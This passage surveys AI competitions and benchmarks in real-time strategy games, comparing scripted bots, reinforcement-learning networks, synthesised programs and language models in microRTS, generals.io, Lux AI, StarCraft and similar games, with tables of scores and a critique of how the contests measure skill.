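The microRTS AI competition (2025) added an informal track for methods that need more time or unusual software, and it changed the maps. All ten published maps measured 16 by 16 squares, a size at which RAISocketAI had done very well, and they no longer included the large map on which scripts had beaten it. A neural network's win on these maps would therefore be weaker evidence of general skill than a win in 2023. According to IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition* (2025), the organisers expected about ten entries and were aiming mainly at students and others learning to program AI.

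In 2026 the game also became a test for language models. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, part of the IEEE WCCI conference, runs every entrant against the same six bots on an 8 by 8 and a 16 by 16 map and averages the two scores. Its *Competition Rules* set the order and points.

| Order | Opponent | Points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RandomBiasedAI, which acts mostly at random | 10 |
| 2 | HeavyRush | 20 |
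| 3 | LightRush | 15 |
| 4 | WorkerRush | 15 |
| 5 | Tiamat | 20 |
| 6 | CoacAI | 20 |

An entrant that fails to win is eliminated, though a draw still earns half the points. A win in less than half the allowed time earns 20% more points. The six bots are a reference set of opponents, which has the usual drawback that entrants can tune their programs to it.

The elimination rule makes the score less informative. A bot that would beat CoacAI but loses to HeavyRush scores at most 12. The order is also odd, because HeavyRush comes before two opponents that the organisers consider easier. In Leenders and colleagues' ranking, HeavyRush was the weakest of the 13 bots. A bot that quickly beats the first four opponents and then loses to Tiamat gets 72 points and a B without beating any bot from the "hard" group.

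Chance can also matter a lot, since the benchmark program plays one game per opponent by default. An entrant with an 80% chance of winning each game would beat all six opponents only about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test and playing every opponent even after a loss would give a much better measure.

It is also unclear how much a score reflects the language model. Entrants write a Java program that can give high-level orders such as "attack this unit" or "gather from here", with existing code handling the pathfinding. The program doesn't have to call a language model. According to the MicroRTS LLM Competition's *How to Submit Your Agent*, official games run on whatever models the organisers have on their server, by default Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024. Entrants can report results with a stronger model, but the organisers keep these separate from the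 official scores. A low official score could come from a weak model, a bad prompt or poor Java code, so it is little evidence of what the best language models of 2026 can do.

Games last up to 15 minutes. A game that runs for all 1,500 cycles allowed on the small map can therefore average up to 0.6 seconds per cycle, six times the limit in the main contest.

### Programs that write strategies

The contest baseline 2L is a method that automatically generates strategies in Microlanguage, a small programming language for microRTS. These strategies consist of loops and conditions, so a person can read them. A program can also give some instructions priority over others, for example by having a unit gather resources only if it can't attack.

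*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) explains how a computer can find such a program. The computer starts with a random program, makes several copies with part of the code replaced, has each copy play, and continues with the best. When no copy is better than the current program, it starts again from a different one. The opponents come from self-play. In the simplest version, each new program only has to beat the previous one, which can lead to the rock-paper-scissors cycles that AlphaStar's league had to avoid. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023) introduced an alternative, 2L, and compared it with this method and two others.

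In the 2023 contest, 2L and Mayari won about the same number of games against each other. The strategies found by computer search were about as good as those written by the best human programmer in the field, at least in that match-up.

The search wastes much of its time on changes that don't affect how the program plays, such as adding an instruction under a condition that can never be true. Moraes and Lelis therefore built a library of code fragments and kept only one of those that chose the same actions in a collection of game states. Replacing code with fragments from this library led to much stronger strategies from the same number of games. These strategies compared favourably with the three latest contest winners, including RAISocketAI.

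*InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) gets its fragments from a language model instead. It gives the model a description of the game and of the language the strategies are written in, and asks for complete strategies. These are seldom good, but they contain useful parts, such as a routine for gathering resources. InnateCoder breaks them up, removes fragments that behave like others, and searches for better combinations. It uses random code in 40% of its changes, so that it isn't limited to what the model generated. On maps from 9 by 8 to 64 by 64, it needed fewer games than searches that started without these fragments.

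The language model runs before the search begins, so it adds no delay during a game. The model needs only a rough knowledge of what a player does in an RTS game and doesn't have to play well.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

The microRTS results don't directly test whether synthesised programs cope better with new situations than neural networks do, as supporters of such programs often claim. Moraes and Lelis reused their library from one map on six others, but searched for a new strategy on each. Goodfriend similarly trained RAISocketAI further on individual maps. In both cases, earlier work made it easier to learn a new map, but neither result shows that a finished strategy would work on a new map without further search or training.

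WorkerRush can run on any map without changes, because "attack the nearest enemy" means the same on every grid. But a script that runs on a new map can still lose there because its plan doesn't suit the map. On BloodBath, WorkerRush was the only opponent in Goodfriend's test that RAISocketAI could beat.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) examine the evidence from other tasks. They accept that programs may generalise better than neural networks, but argue that the usual experiments don't show it. They repeated several of these experiments with better conditions for the networks. Co-author Levi Lelis also works on synthesised strategies for microRTS, so the criticism comes from within the field.

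The first was a car-racing simulator. In the original study, networks drove faster than programs on the training tracks but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original study used $\beta = 1$. Reducing it to 0.5 made speed less valuable compared with staying on course.

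On the easier training track, the average lap time rose from 54 seconds to 77, compared with 61 for the program. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish this track, about three quarters could also complete one new track and 69% could complete the other. All four that learned the harder training track could complete both of its test tracks. Another 28 networks never learned to finish their training track. The experiment shows that a network can generalise here, but not that training one is as dependable as using a program.

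In the second task, called Karel, a robot moves around a grid. Networks and programs were learned on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, then tested on a 100 by 100 grid. The earlier study had given some networks the whole grid as input, while the programs could check only the squares next to the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. The table shows average scores on the large grid, with 1 being the best possible score.

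| Player | Stairs | Maze | Top off | Four corners | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees neighbouring squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With a limited view, the network can learn a rule that works in a maze of any size, such as following the wall on its right. Most of the programs' advantage had come from the observations they received.

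The third task was to get a car out of a tight parking space, with less room in the test than in training. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but the networks solved slightly more cases on average, 18% compared with 16% for the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues propose testing tasks that require a form of memory that is hard for neural networks to learn, such as a list of places still to visit. Their example is a maze with few walls. A language model combined with a search procedure produced a program that used breadth-first search, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and solved mazes of every size. Networks scored about 0.1 even on the small mazes they were trained on. This is weak evidence about generalisation, because the networks had not learned the original task. The language model had also presumably seen the algorithm many times in its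 training data. The program also solved an easier problem than a walking robot would face, because it could examine squares in any order without having to travel between them.

Some of these explanations may apply to microRTS, although none of the experiments used an RTS game. Goodfriend suspects that networks trained on small maps learned to gather resources and chase enemies only over short distances. Giving the network each enemy's position relative to each unit might help, as the limited view did in Karel. Goodfriend's success with imitation on BloodBath is further evidence that a change in training can narrow the gap.

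Leenders and colleagues give another example, with new opponents on a familiar map. They trained one network in the usual way and another to follow commands, such as producing Heavy units or expanding the economy. During a game, a separate learned component chooses the commands. Both networks had the same basic design and the same amount of training. The table gives win rates in percent against some of the stronger bots, over about 100 games per bot.

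| Opponent | Met in training | Ordinary network | Network with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1 | 34 |
| TMA | Yes | 100 | 95 |
| ObiBotKenobi | No | 55 | 97 |
| Mayari | Yes | 100 | 98 |
| CoacAI | Yes | 98 | 100 |
| Droplet | No | 96 | 96 |

The ordinary network beat the 2024 contest winner every time but almost never beat RAISocketAI. Against the six training opponents, its average win rate was about 93% and the other network's was about 97%, so a test against those opponents alone would have shown only a small gap. When the two networks played each other, the ordinary one lost 97 of 100 decisive games. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

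Surprisingly, the second network did about as well with one fixed set of commands per opponent as it did when it changed its commands to suit the opponent. Nearly all the best fixed sets called for Light soldiers, and the main exception was the set for CoacAI. In one experiment, switching the army command from Light to Heavy partway through games against CoacAI turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. Practising many plans may have prepared the network for more situations, even though it later used only a few of those plans.

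## Open contests in simpler strategy games: Planet Wars, generals.io and Lux AI

Some contests in simpler strategy games attract more than a hundred entries, far more than microRTS contests do. Entrants can write rules, use search or train a policy, so the standings depend on what people could build before the deadline as well as on which approach plays best.

These games leave out different parts of a full RTS game. The table also includes CodeCraft, which one programmer used to compare a trained network with scripts.

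| Game | Timing | Hidden information | Missing from a full RTS game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Wars | Real time, 20 steps a second | None in the main league | Buildings, types of unit |
| generals.io | Simultaneous turns of half a second | Fog of war | Types of unit, several orders at once |
| CodeCraft | Real time | Limited sight | Buildings, upgrades |
| Lux AI | Simultaneous turns | Varies by season | Real-time play, most types of unit |

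### Planet Wars

In Planet Wars, planets produce ships for their owner, and players send the ships to capture more planets. A player mainly has to decide where to attack and how many ships to keep for defence.

The first 2025 contest took place at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. Each program played 1,200 games in the main league.

| Program | Win rate |
|---|---|
| TeamTitansAgentV3 | 99.0% |
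| Greedy Lookahead Agent | 62.7% |
| FlexibleEvoAgent, first version | 60.3% |
| Greedy Heuristic Agent | 58.8% |
| Better Greedy Agent | 55.5% |
| FlexibleEvoAgent, second version | 55.4% |
| Greedy Heuristic Agent, remote | 52.2% |
| SmarterAgent4 | 48.2% |
| Dynamic RHEA Phase-Aware Agent | 21.3% |
| Careful Random Agent | 12.2% |
| TorchAgent | 0.3% |

The winner, from the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, won all but about 12 of its games. If it played each of the ten opponents 120 times, it won at least 90% of its games against each, so adding copies of an opponent could hardly have changed its rank. But much of the field consisted of simple programs, so its 99% win rate doesn't show how it would do against stronger ones.

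TorchAgent was a neural network. The name of its model file suggests PPO training, perhaps only against a random opponent. It lost nearly every game to a mostly random player, so it had barely learned the game, and its score is very weak evidence against learned policies.

According to the organiser Simon Lucas, TeamTitans combined good hand-written heuristics with a simulator that estimated the consequences of proposed actions. This resembles UAlbertaBot's use of a combat simulator. Lucas (2026) reports in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* that the same version also won at the 2026 AAMAS conference, and that "human ingenuity and RL" had produced the best results so far.

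In a smaller GECCO league with hidden information, another TeamTitans program won 75% of 300 games against three opponents. That league used only the default game settings.

### Why the organisers dropped TrueSkill

TeamTitansV3 won again at the IEEE Conference on Games in 2025, where the organisers changed the scoring after the games had begun. They had planned to use TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising result changes the estimate more when the uncertainty is larger.

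planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Specifics* (2025) explains that the ratings were unstable and often disagreed with both head-to-head results and average win rates. The organisers do not give a cause. One possibility is that TrueSkill updates its estimates game by game, so the order of the games can matter. Non-transitive results would also cause trouble, as they do for Elo.

The organisers ranked the programs by average win rate instead and checked the ranking against the head-to-head results. An average win rate doesn't depend on the order of the games, and anyone can recalculate it from the results.

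According to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results* (2025), each set of games used a random number of planets, share of neutral planets, growth rate and ship speed. A rule tuned for slow ships might send help too early or attack too late when ships are fast. A program that simulates its plans can adjust to the new speed without retraining if its simulator uses the current settings. This may be one reason TeamTitans did so well.

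The random settings are a better test of generalisation than a single fixed game would be. But the organisers published the ranges in advance, so entrants could test their programs on similar games, much as learned teams in SMACv2 train on the same kinds of battle they later face.

### A scripted champion in generals.io

In generals.io, two players start with one "general" each on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. They gather armies, capture land and castles that produce more soldiers, and try to find the enemy general in the fog of war and capture it. Capturing a castle takes at least 40 soldiers, which leaves the player open to attack for a while.

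Each player gets one move per turn, and the game carries out both moves at the same time. A program therefore can't win by issuing more commands than a person, which critics suspected AlphaStar of doing.

For years, the strongest bot was Human.exe, which was written by hand. Each turn, it checks about thirty plans in a fixed order and plays the first that applies. It also estimates the positions of hidden armies using what it last saw and the scoreboard, which shows each player's total land and army.

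Matej Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes two attempts to beat it with a neural network. The first began with imitation learning. Straka downloaded 347,000 human games but used only 16,320, partly because many of the others had long stretches in which nobody moved. A network trained on data that included those games learned to do nothing.

After imitation learning, the network ranked among the top 150 players, and self-play took it into the top 100. But it attacked in nearly every situation, and people who defended well could beat it. Straka therefore added a reward for getting ahead:

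$$r' = r + \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the usual reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $\phi(s)$ measures the network's lead in land, soldiers and castles in state $s$. The next state is $s'$, and $\gamma$, which sets the weight of later rewards, was 1. The network earns a bonus for capturing land but loses the same amount if it loses that land, so it can't accumulate bonuses by repeatedly capturing and losing the same land.

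Trained with this reward against a small pool of its older versions, the network won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe. The 95% interval is 50.6% to 59.0%, so the learned player was probably better than the scripted one, but not by much.

For the second attempt, Straka used far more training games and dropped the human data, the extra reward and the pool of opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their new simulator ran at over 40 million turns per second on one graphics card when it only had to process random moves. They trained the network for seven days on four cards.

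A network that starts with random moves almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map. Training therefore began with the generals only two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages. The network moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against a player making random moves.

The finished network beat Human.exe in all 13 of their rated games. It also won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and led all ten weekly standings during its two months there. Within one research project, learning went from slightly better than scripting in this game to clearly better. The finished network also had a different design from the first, but Straka credits the result largely to the greater amount of training.

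The ladder also tested repeated play better than AlphaStar's 90 anonymous games did, because the network's weights stayed fixed and its strongest opponents knew they were playing a bot. One of them, Mithraaaa, won only 67 of 256 games against it. Another top player, shimatetsu, won 18 of 50.

Weak evidence suggests that these two players were improving. In Straka's earlier count, they had won 70 of 269 games between them. If the later totals extend that count, they won 15 of the next 37, though chance could explain the difference.

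### One week to train a player

In 2026, EquiLibre Technologies, where Schmid works, and UFAL, a research institute at Charles University in Prague, ran a generals.io contest. They changed the game's rules to stop people from entering an existing bot. Arnold (2026), who took up the contest as a deep reinforcement learning project, describes finishing third of 116 in the one-week first phase.

Arnold heard about the contest only a few days before it began and had little experience training several players against each other. A cloud provider supplied a little over $1,000 of computing time in exchange for feedback on its product. Arnold stopped working on the bot after the first week, and it slipped to fifth of 157 as others improved.

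The top-ranked entry came from the developer whose bot was also ranked first in the world on generals.io. Experience with the original game probably helped, even though the organisers had changed the rules, so the order at the top partly reflects earlier work on the game. The third-place result still shows that a relative newcomer could train a competitive player in a week.

A week is very little time for this kind of training. Straka and colleagues' final run would have filled the whole first phase, leaving no time to fix a mistake and start again. Their experiments suggest how the best method depends on the deadline. After 24 hours on one graphics card, networks with the extra reward for land, soldiers and castles led those without it by 150 Elo points on average, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points. Someone with a few days and one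 card would probably do better with the extra reward, even though the best network didn't need it.

Many games continue long after one side has effectively won, and training on the remaining moves changes the network very little. Straka and colleagues also saved time by training only on the quarter of moves in each round whose outcomes differed most from the network's predictions. This let them complete twice as many rounds of training in a day.

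### CodeCraft

A longer project shows how much work can go into a short training run. Clemens Winter created CodeCraft to teach a brother to program. Players write code to command drones, which gather minerals, build more drones and fight. In *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Winter describes training neural networks to play the game instead.

The networks learned by self-play, and training a good one took less than a day on a single graphics card. Winter had expected the project to take about six months, but it took two years. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* mentions thousands of experiment runs during that time.

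During training, the networks settled too early on a few kinds of drone. To counter this, Winter varied the prices. If a network rarely built drones with a certain part, that part became cheaper, which encouraged the network to build them and learn to fight with and against them. The prices then moved back towards their normal values. This greatly improved the networks, especially against a strong learned opponent that used a different mix of drones.

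Winter tested the networks against two older scripts. Replicator builds up its economy, then attacks with swarms of small drones, and the networks won 90% to 98% of their games against it. Destroyer sends out cheap scouts to find the enemy's main drone, then attacks with stronger ones. The networks typically won about 70% of their games against Destroyer.

Part of Replicator's poor result comes from the interface. Winter had tuned it to give orders on every step of the game, but in the tests both sides could act only on every tenth step. A version tuned to the slower pace would have been a fairer opponent.

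Some behavior that had worked in self-play left the networks vulnerable to Destroyer. They often sent their army to where they had last seen an enemy, because in training they usually found the enemy's army there. Destroyer's fast scouts could therefore draw the networks' army away and leave their main drone undefended. Late in the game, Destroyer also built a very large drone of a kind the networks had never encountered.

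Another weakness came from Winter's hand-written rule that the networks' drones always fire at the nearest enemy. In self-play, every opponent followed this rule, so a damaged drone was safe if it moved just behind its allies, and the networks had no chance to learn a better defence. Destroyer could pick out damaged drones and kill them there.

### Lux AI

Lux AI runs on Kaggle, a website for programming and data science contests. In the first season, in 2021, players gathered resources by day to keep their cities lit at night. *Welcome to the Lux AI Challenge Season 2!* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 22,000 submissions from over 1,100 teams. The submissions ranged from scripts to deep reinforcement learning.

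The winner, Toad Brigade, used a network trained by reinforcement learning. A trained model also took fourth place. Takuwwwo's *Code for the 4th Solution (Team Durrett) at Kaggle LuxAI 2021* lists a computer with two ordinary gaming graphics cards, so a learned player could do well in this contest without a company's computing budget.

Imitation made learning even easier, because Kaggle publishes the games. Uto (2021), in *Lux AI 34th Place Solution*, trained a network on about 1,000 games won by Toad Brigade. Imitation needs no self-play or reward design, but it depends on someone else having built a good player. If twenty teams reached the top ranks by copying the leader, their learned entries would not count as twenty independent successes for reinforcement learning.

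The second season had a longer production chain. Robots collected ice and ore, factories turned these into water and metal, and the score depended on growing lichen. A programmer can script these steps directly, but a network trained from scratch has to discover them. *Lux AI Season 2 Training* (2023) describes rewarding a network for the early steps first, then gradually shifting the reward to lichen and winning.

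The size of the game also caused problems. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) describes an entry trained by self-play on maps of 48 by 48 squares. Its developers first had to convert the game's lists of units into a form the network could use. Scripts don't need this conversion, so the new rules probably made it harder to get started with learning than with scripting.

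The organisers made training easier for a later edition of the second season. They supplied a version of the game that runs on graphics cards, along with rule-based, reinforcement learning and imitation learning bots as starting points, according to *Lux AI Challenge Season 2 NeurIPS Edition*. Players in that edition could see the full game state, which helps scripted bots as well as learned ones.

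Lux AI's third season hid part of the game state and some of the settings, so a fixed plan could fail when the settings changed. Lux AI also provided a simulator, whose speed test ran 16,384 games at once. These changes probably favoured learning, since a network could train quickly under many different settings.

Uto took part again and finished ninth. Uto's slides, published under the username kuto_bopro (2025), describe a network trained on the decisions that Frog Parade, one of the top teams, made in thousands of games. The bot was a hybrid, because separate code estimated the hidden settings and an assignment algorithm used the network's predictions to choose the units' actions.

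None of these accounts from the second and third seasons comes from a winner. They are good evidence that learned and hybrid entries were practical, but they can't show which approach was strongest.

### Who enters with what

A contest compares finished programs, so it leaves out methods that people abandoned before the deadline. *HaliteIV Bot* describes an entry in another Kaggle game about gathering resources. The team considered deep reinforcement learning but entered a bot made entirely of rules, so its result can't show how well they would have done with a neural network.

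Training can also fail in ways that use up much of the time in a short contest. An entrant in the turn-based *Spring Challenge 2021*, on the programming site CodinGame, found that self-play often ended with both sides waiting for most of the game. A script with a similar fault would usually be quicker to fix, because its author could look for the rule that made it wait.

*reCurse's Codingame Winter Challenge 2024 Postmortem* (reCurse, 2025) describes winning a CodinGame contest with a trained network and search. It was the fourth contest in a row in which reCurse had used this combination. Someone who already has working training code can spend a short contest adapting it to the new game, while a beginner has to write and debug it first. A win by an entrant with existing code therefore partly results from work done for earlier contests.

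The hardware used during games matters as well as the hardware used for training. Straka and colleagues' network, which had about 15 million parameters, was able to run on a laptop without a graphics card because generals.io allows half a second per move, five times the limit Goodfriend faced in microRTS. A much shorter limit can exclude a strong network that would be fast enough for generals.io.

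## Language models that play the game directly

A large language model can take many seconds to choose a move, while the trained networks in generals.io and microRTS take a fraction of a second. Most language models also take text as input instead of grids of numbers. Researchers have still used them as players since 2023, because a model trained on a lot of text about StarCraft may produce a sensible strategy before it has played a game.

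### From game state to order

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, which several later systems build on. It converts game data into a written list of the player's resources, units, buildings and research, plus any enemies in view. The model chooses actions from a fixed list, such as training a Stalker or building a Gateway. Hand-written scripts then determine where buildings go and which enemies units attack. Similarly, TStarBot1's network chose among scripted actions.

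Asking the model about every new observation would take too long, so a method called Chain of Summarization shortens each observation with simple rules and gives the model several at once. Following the prompt, the model writes an overview, a guess at the enemy's strategy, suggestions and finally a set number of decisions. Code then finds the action names in the reply and queues them, and the game carries them out one step at a time.

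In one example, 15 minutes and 27 seconds into a game, the model's side had 48 workers, seven Void Rays (flying Protoss ships), 3,005 unspent minerals and 4,872 unspent gas. The enemy's visible army was mainly ground troops. The model described its economy as stable and gave five orders: a Stalker, an Immortal, a Gateway, a shield battery and a new base. If each order buys one item, the total cost is a little over 1,000 minerals, which leaves about two thirds of the minerals unspent. A sensible analysis helps little if the player can't give orders fast enough to spend its income.

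### What beating level 5 meant

Ma, Mi and colleagues tested ten models playing Protoss against the built-in Zerg AI at level 5. They report that most of the models defeated it, which is true only if winning at least one game counts as defeating it.

| Model | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 |
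| GLM-4 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 |

The tenth model, Llama 2 70B, could not produce usable commands. TStarBot1 had won at least 95% of its games at this level in 2018, although it played a different race and used its own set of actions.

The fine-tuned models learned from records of GPT-3.5's games that left out its written reasoning, and they mostly produced large numbers of Stalkers. Qwen 1.8B, a tiny model, won nearly as often as GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning only on the wins that made best use of the population limit gave 54 wins in 100 games, about the same rate as GPT-3.5. So a model that repeats one simple army plan can do about as well here as one that writes out an analysis first.

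The win rate also depended heavily on the prompt. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 won none of its games at level 5. With a longer prompt that told it to review its economy and technology and suggest improvements, it won 50%. At level 6, it won only 8% even with the longer prompt.

Qwen 1.8B also played four people in real time. It won all ten games against a novice and five of ten against a Gold league player, but none of its 20 games against the other two, a Grandmaster and a professional.

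### Adding memory and prediction

Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, describe EpicStar, which adds a memory of a rule-based bot's earlier wins. The memory holds 4,592 moments from five games that the bot won against levels 6 and 7. During a new game, EpicStar finds the most similar moments recorded at the same game time and copies the bot's action. At intervals it also prompts a language model for three actions, which it uses when the recorded action is to do nothing.

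The table gives win rates in percent. GPT-4 Turbo played 20 games and the other EpicStar versions 40 per level.

| Player | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Summarization, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55 | 8 |
| Chain of Summarization, GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | – |
| EpicStar, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5 | 15 |
| EpicStar, GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | – |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o mini | 67.5 | 30 |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o | 65 | 27.5 |
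| EpicStar without the model's suggestions | 60 | 17.5 |

The version in the last row never calls a language model during a game, according to the published algorithm, yet it did slightly better than the full system with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o mini's suggestions added 12.5 points at level 6, but with 40 games each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. EpicStar's results may therefore come more from the rule-based bot than from the language model.

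The comparison with Chain of Summarization is also inexact. Wu and Hu took its win rates from the earlier study, which used different maps and game versions, and they had changed the attack and defence scripts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, paired the playing model with a second model that predicts the state of the game five seconds ahead. The playing model proposes an action, reads the prediction, then confirms or changes the action. In one case it planned a supply depot, which raises the population limit. The second model predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, with 18 places under the limit still free, so the playing model trained a worker instead.

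Zhang and colleagues report win-rate gains of 30%, 15% and 30% against levels 5, 6 and 7. The predictions of money and construction were much more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, but the predictions of enemy positions were slightly less accurate than that assumption. The gains probably came from keeping better track of money and construction, and little from anticipating the opponent.

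### A fast model and a slow planner

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-Star*, split the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra writes a plan, which takes a median of 27.6 seconds. JEV, a model that picks one option from a list, chooses the next action in a median of 0.42 seconds. The game continues while both are working. This is how the system built its second base in a game against level 7:

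| Game time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:34.3 | GPT-6's plan takes effect: start a second base at around 19 workers |
| 2:56.3 | JEV receives the current state, with 400 minerals and one base |
| 2:56.8 | JEV's choice arrives, and code sends the building order |
| 3:05.2 | The new base appears in the game data |

A half-second delay hardly matters for a building, but a plan is based on a situation that is nearly half a minute old by the time the plan arrives. GPT-6 therefore sets goals that stay useful for longer, such as how many bases to have or when to attack, and JEV follows the old plan until a new one is ready.

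The code around the two models handles much of the play. It offers JEV only options that are possible and affordable, places buildings and carries out orders. It also enforces the plan by hiding cheaper purchases while the player is saving for a base. An earlier version without GPT-6 kept buying whatever it could afford and never had more than 335 minerals when JEV made a choice. A base costs 400, so the code never offered JEV one. That version's game against level 2 reached the 20-minute limit with 68 workers crowded around one base.

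The full system won all four of its games against levels 5 to 7, two of them at level 7, and lost its only game at level 8. This is encouraging but doesn't establish a reliable win rate, because a player with an even chance in each game would win all four about 6% of the time. Every game used the same map and the same pair of races, and the players started with eight workers.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues also tried the approach on 35 SMAC-Hard maps. Adding GPT-6's plans and improving the code raised the number of wins from three to seven, out of 105 battles. The game waited until every unit had its orders, so slow replies can't explain the 98 battles JEV did not win. One weakness was kiting, which means moving a unit away from a short-range enemy while the unit's weapon recharges. JEV did this in only 63 of the 930 cases where such an enemy was nearby and the unit had room to move away. The full-game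 results hardly test this skill, because in full games JEV gives commands to the army rather than to each soldier.

### Destroyed while thinking

In September 2026, Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* ran 171 matches between language models in the original StarCraft, with no pauses. The models played through coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Each listed entrant played 18 games, which is consistent with 19 entrants all playing each other once. Some models entered several times with different reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks.

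| Model and effort | Wins | Losses | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18 | 0 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 2 | 17.2 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 4 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 7 | 8.0 |

Astra's 18 wins imply a true win rate of about 85% or more against this field. It took 12.6 actions per minute, or about one every five seconds. By comparison, MaNa averaged 390 actions per minute against AlphaStar in StarCraft II.

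Swerdlow found that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based. They read the state, thought at length and then gave orders, while the opponent's units kept moving and destroyed theirs. Newer models accounted for the time spent thinking more often, but not always. Codex exploited this weakness by sending a single Protoss worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. Opponents often spent dozens of seconds working out how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime.

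Swerdlow suggests that thinking time may also be why some models did better at lower effort settings, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol won two more games at medium effort than at extra high, which could easily be luck, and Astra did best at its highest setting. Astra gave twice as many orders at low effort but lost four games, so giving more orders did not guarantee a win.

Thinking time doesn't explain every slow game. At its highest setting, Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a soldier. It logged 11,138 tokens of reasoning, which would take less than four minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. This fits Swerdlow's description of Grok's games as a failure to keep observing and acting.

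The winners also played badly. They were slow to develop technology and sent soldiers one or two at a time into defended bases. Codex often made this worse by dividing the game among several subagents that barely communicated. The subagent controlling the army attacked with each new unit, without information about the others' plans for a larger force. Swerdlow judged that no model had got past beginner level, and that a beginner who rushed with photon cannons would have won every game. Swerdlow formed this opinion by watching the matches, as the models played only each other.

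One way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a program before the game that then plays without calling the model. *Compiled Agency* (2026) reports that such a program, written by Astra, won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels of StarCraft II's built-in AI. However, in McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, Astra's Brood War bots won only 7% of their games against three top human-written bots.

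### Stopping the clock

Another way is to pause the game. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests models in Beyond All Reason, a free RTS game with very large armies. In full games, play normally runs for one minute and then stops while the model computes its next orders. A slow model therefore loses no game time, but it still gets few chances to change its orders.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of eight models, won all 30 duels against the easiest built-in AI, but only 43% at the second level and 30% at the third. People using the same interface won all ten duels at every level, so slow reactions cannot be the models' only problem. The gap was wider in games with more players, where no model won more than 20% of its four-player free-for-alls or its team games of three against four, while people won at least 70%.

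*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small RTS game of the same name, played on a 32-by-32 grid. The game has no clock and waits at each step until both players have submitted their orders. The model also controls tactics. It can choose a target for every soldier, while the game engine handles only movement and damage.

Eighteen models played 900 games. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100, Claude Fable 5.1 won 82 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won four. To check whether the weaker models were losing because they misread the text, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues quizzed nine of the 18, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5, about real game states. All nine answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, so the differences in their results came from how they used the information.

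Before the tournament, the researchers also tested each model to find its best settings, and 14 of the 18 did best at the highest reasoning effort tested. If high effort did hurt some models in Brood War Bench, the running clock is therefore a likely cause, though the two games differ in many other ways.

Astra's score partly reflects one successful plan. In 93 of its games, it opened with Marauders, one of TextCraft's soldier types, kept attacking and won. Its four losses began similarly, but Fable and Gemini 3.7 Flash countered the plan well.

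A model can also follow a plan written by another model. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol read Haiku's games against scripted bots and wrote a short handbook of advice. With the final version of the handbook, Haiku won 55% of its games against Claude Sonnet 5, after losing all ten in the tournament. A handbook that Sol wrote from the rules alone brought no wins. No handbook helped Haiku beat Claude Opus 5, which disrupted the recommended opening, and Haiku had no effective response.

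### The model's share of the score

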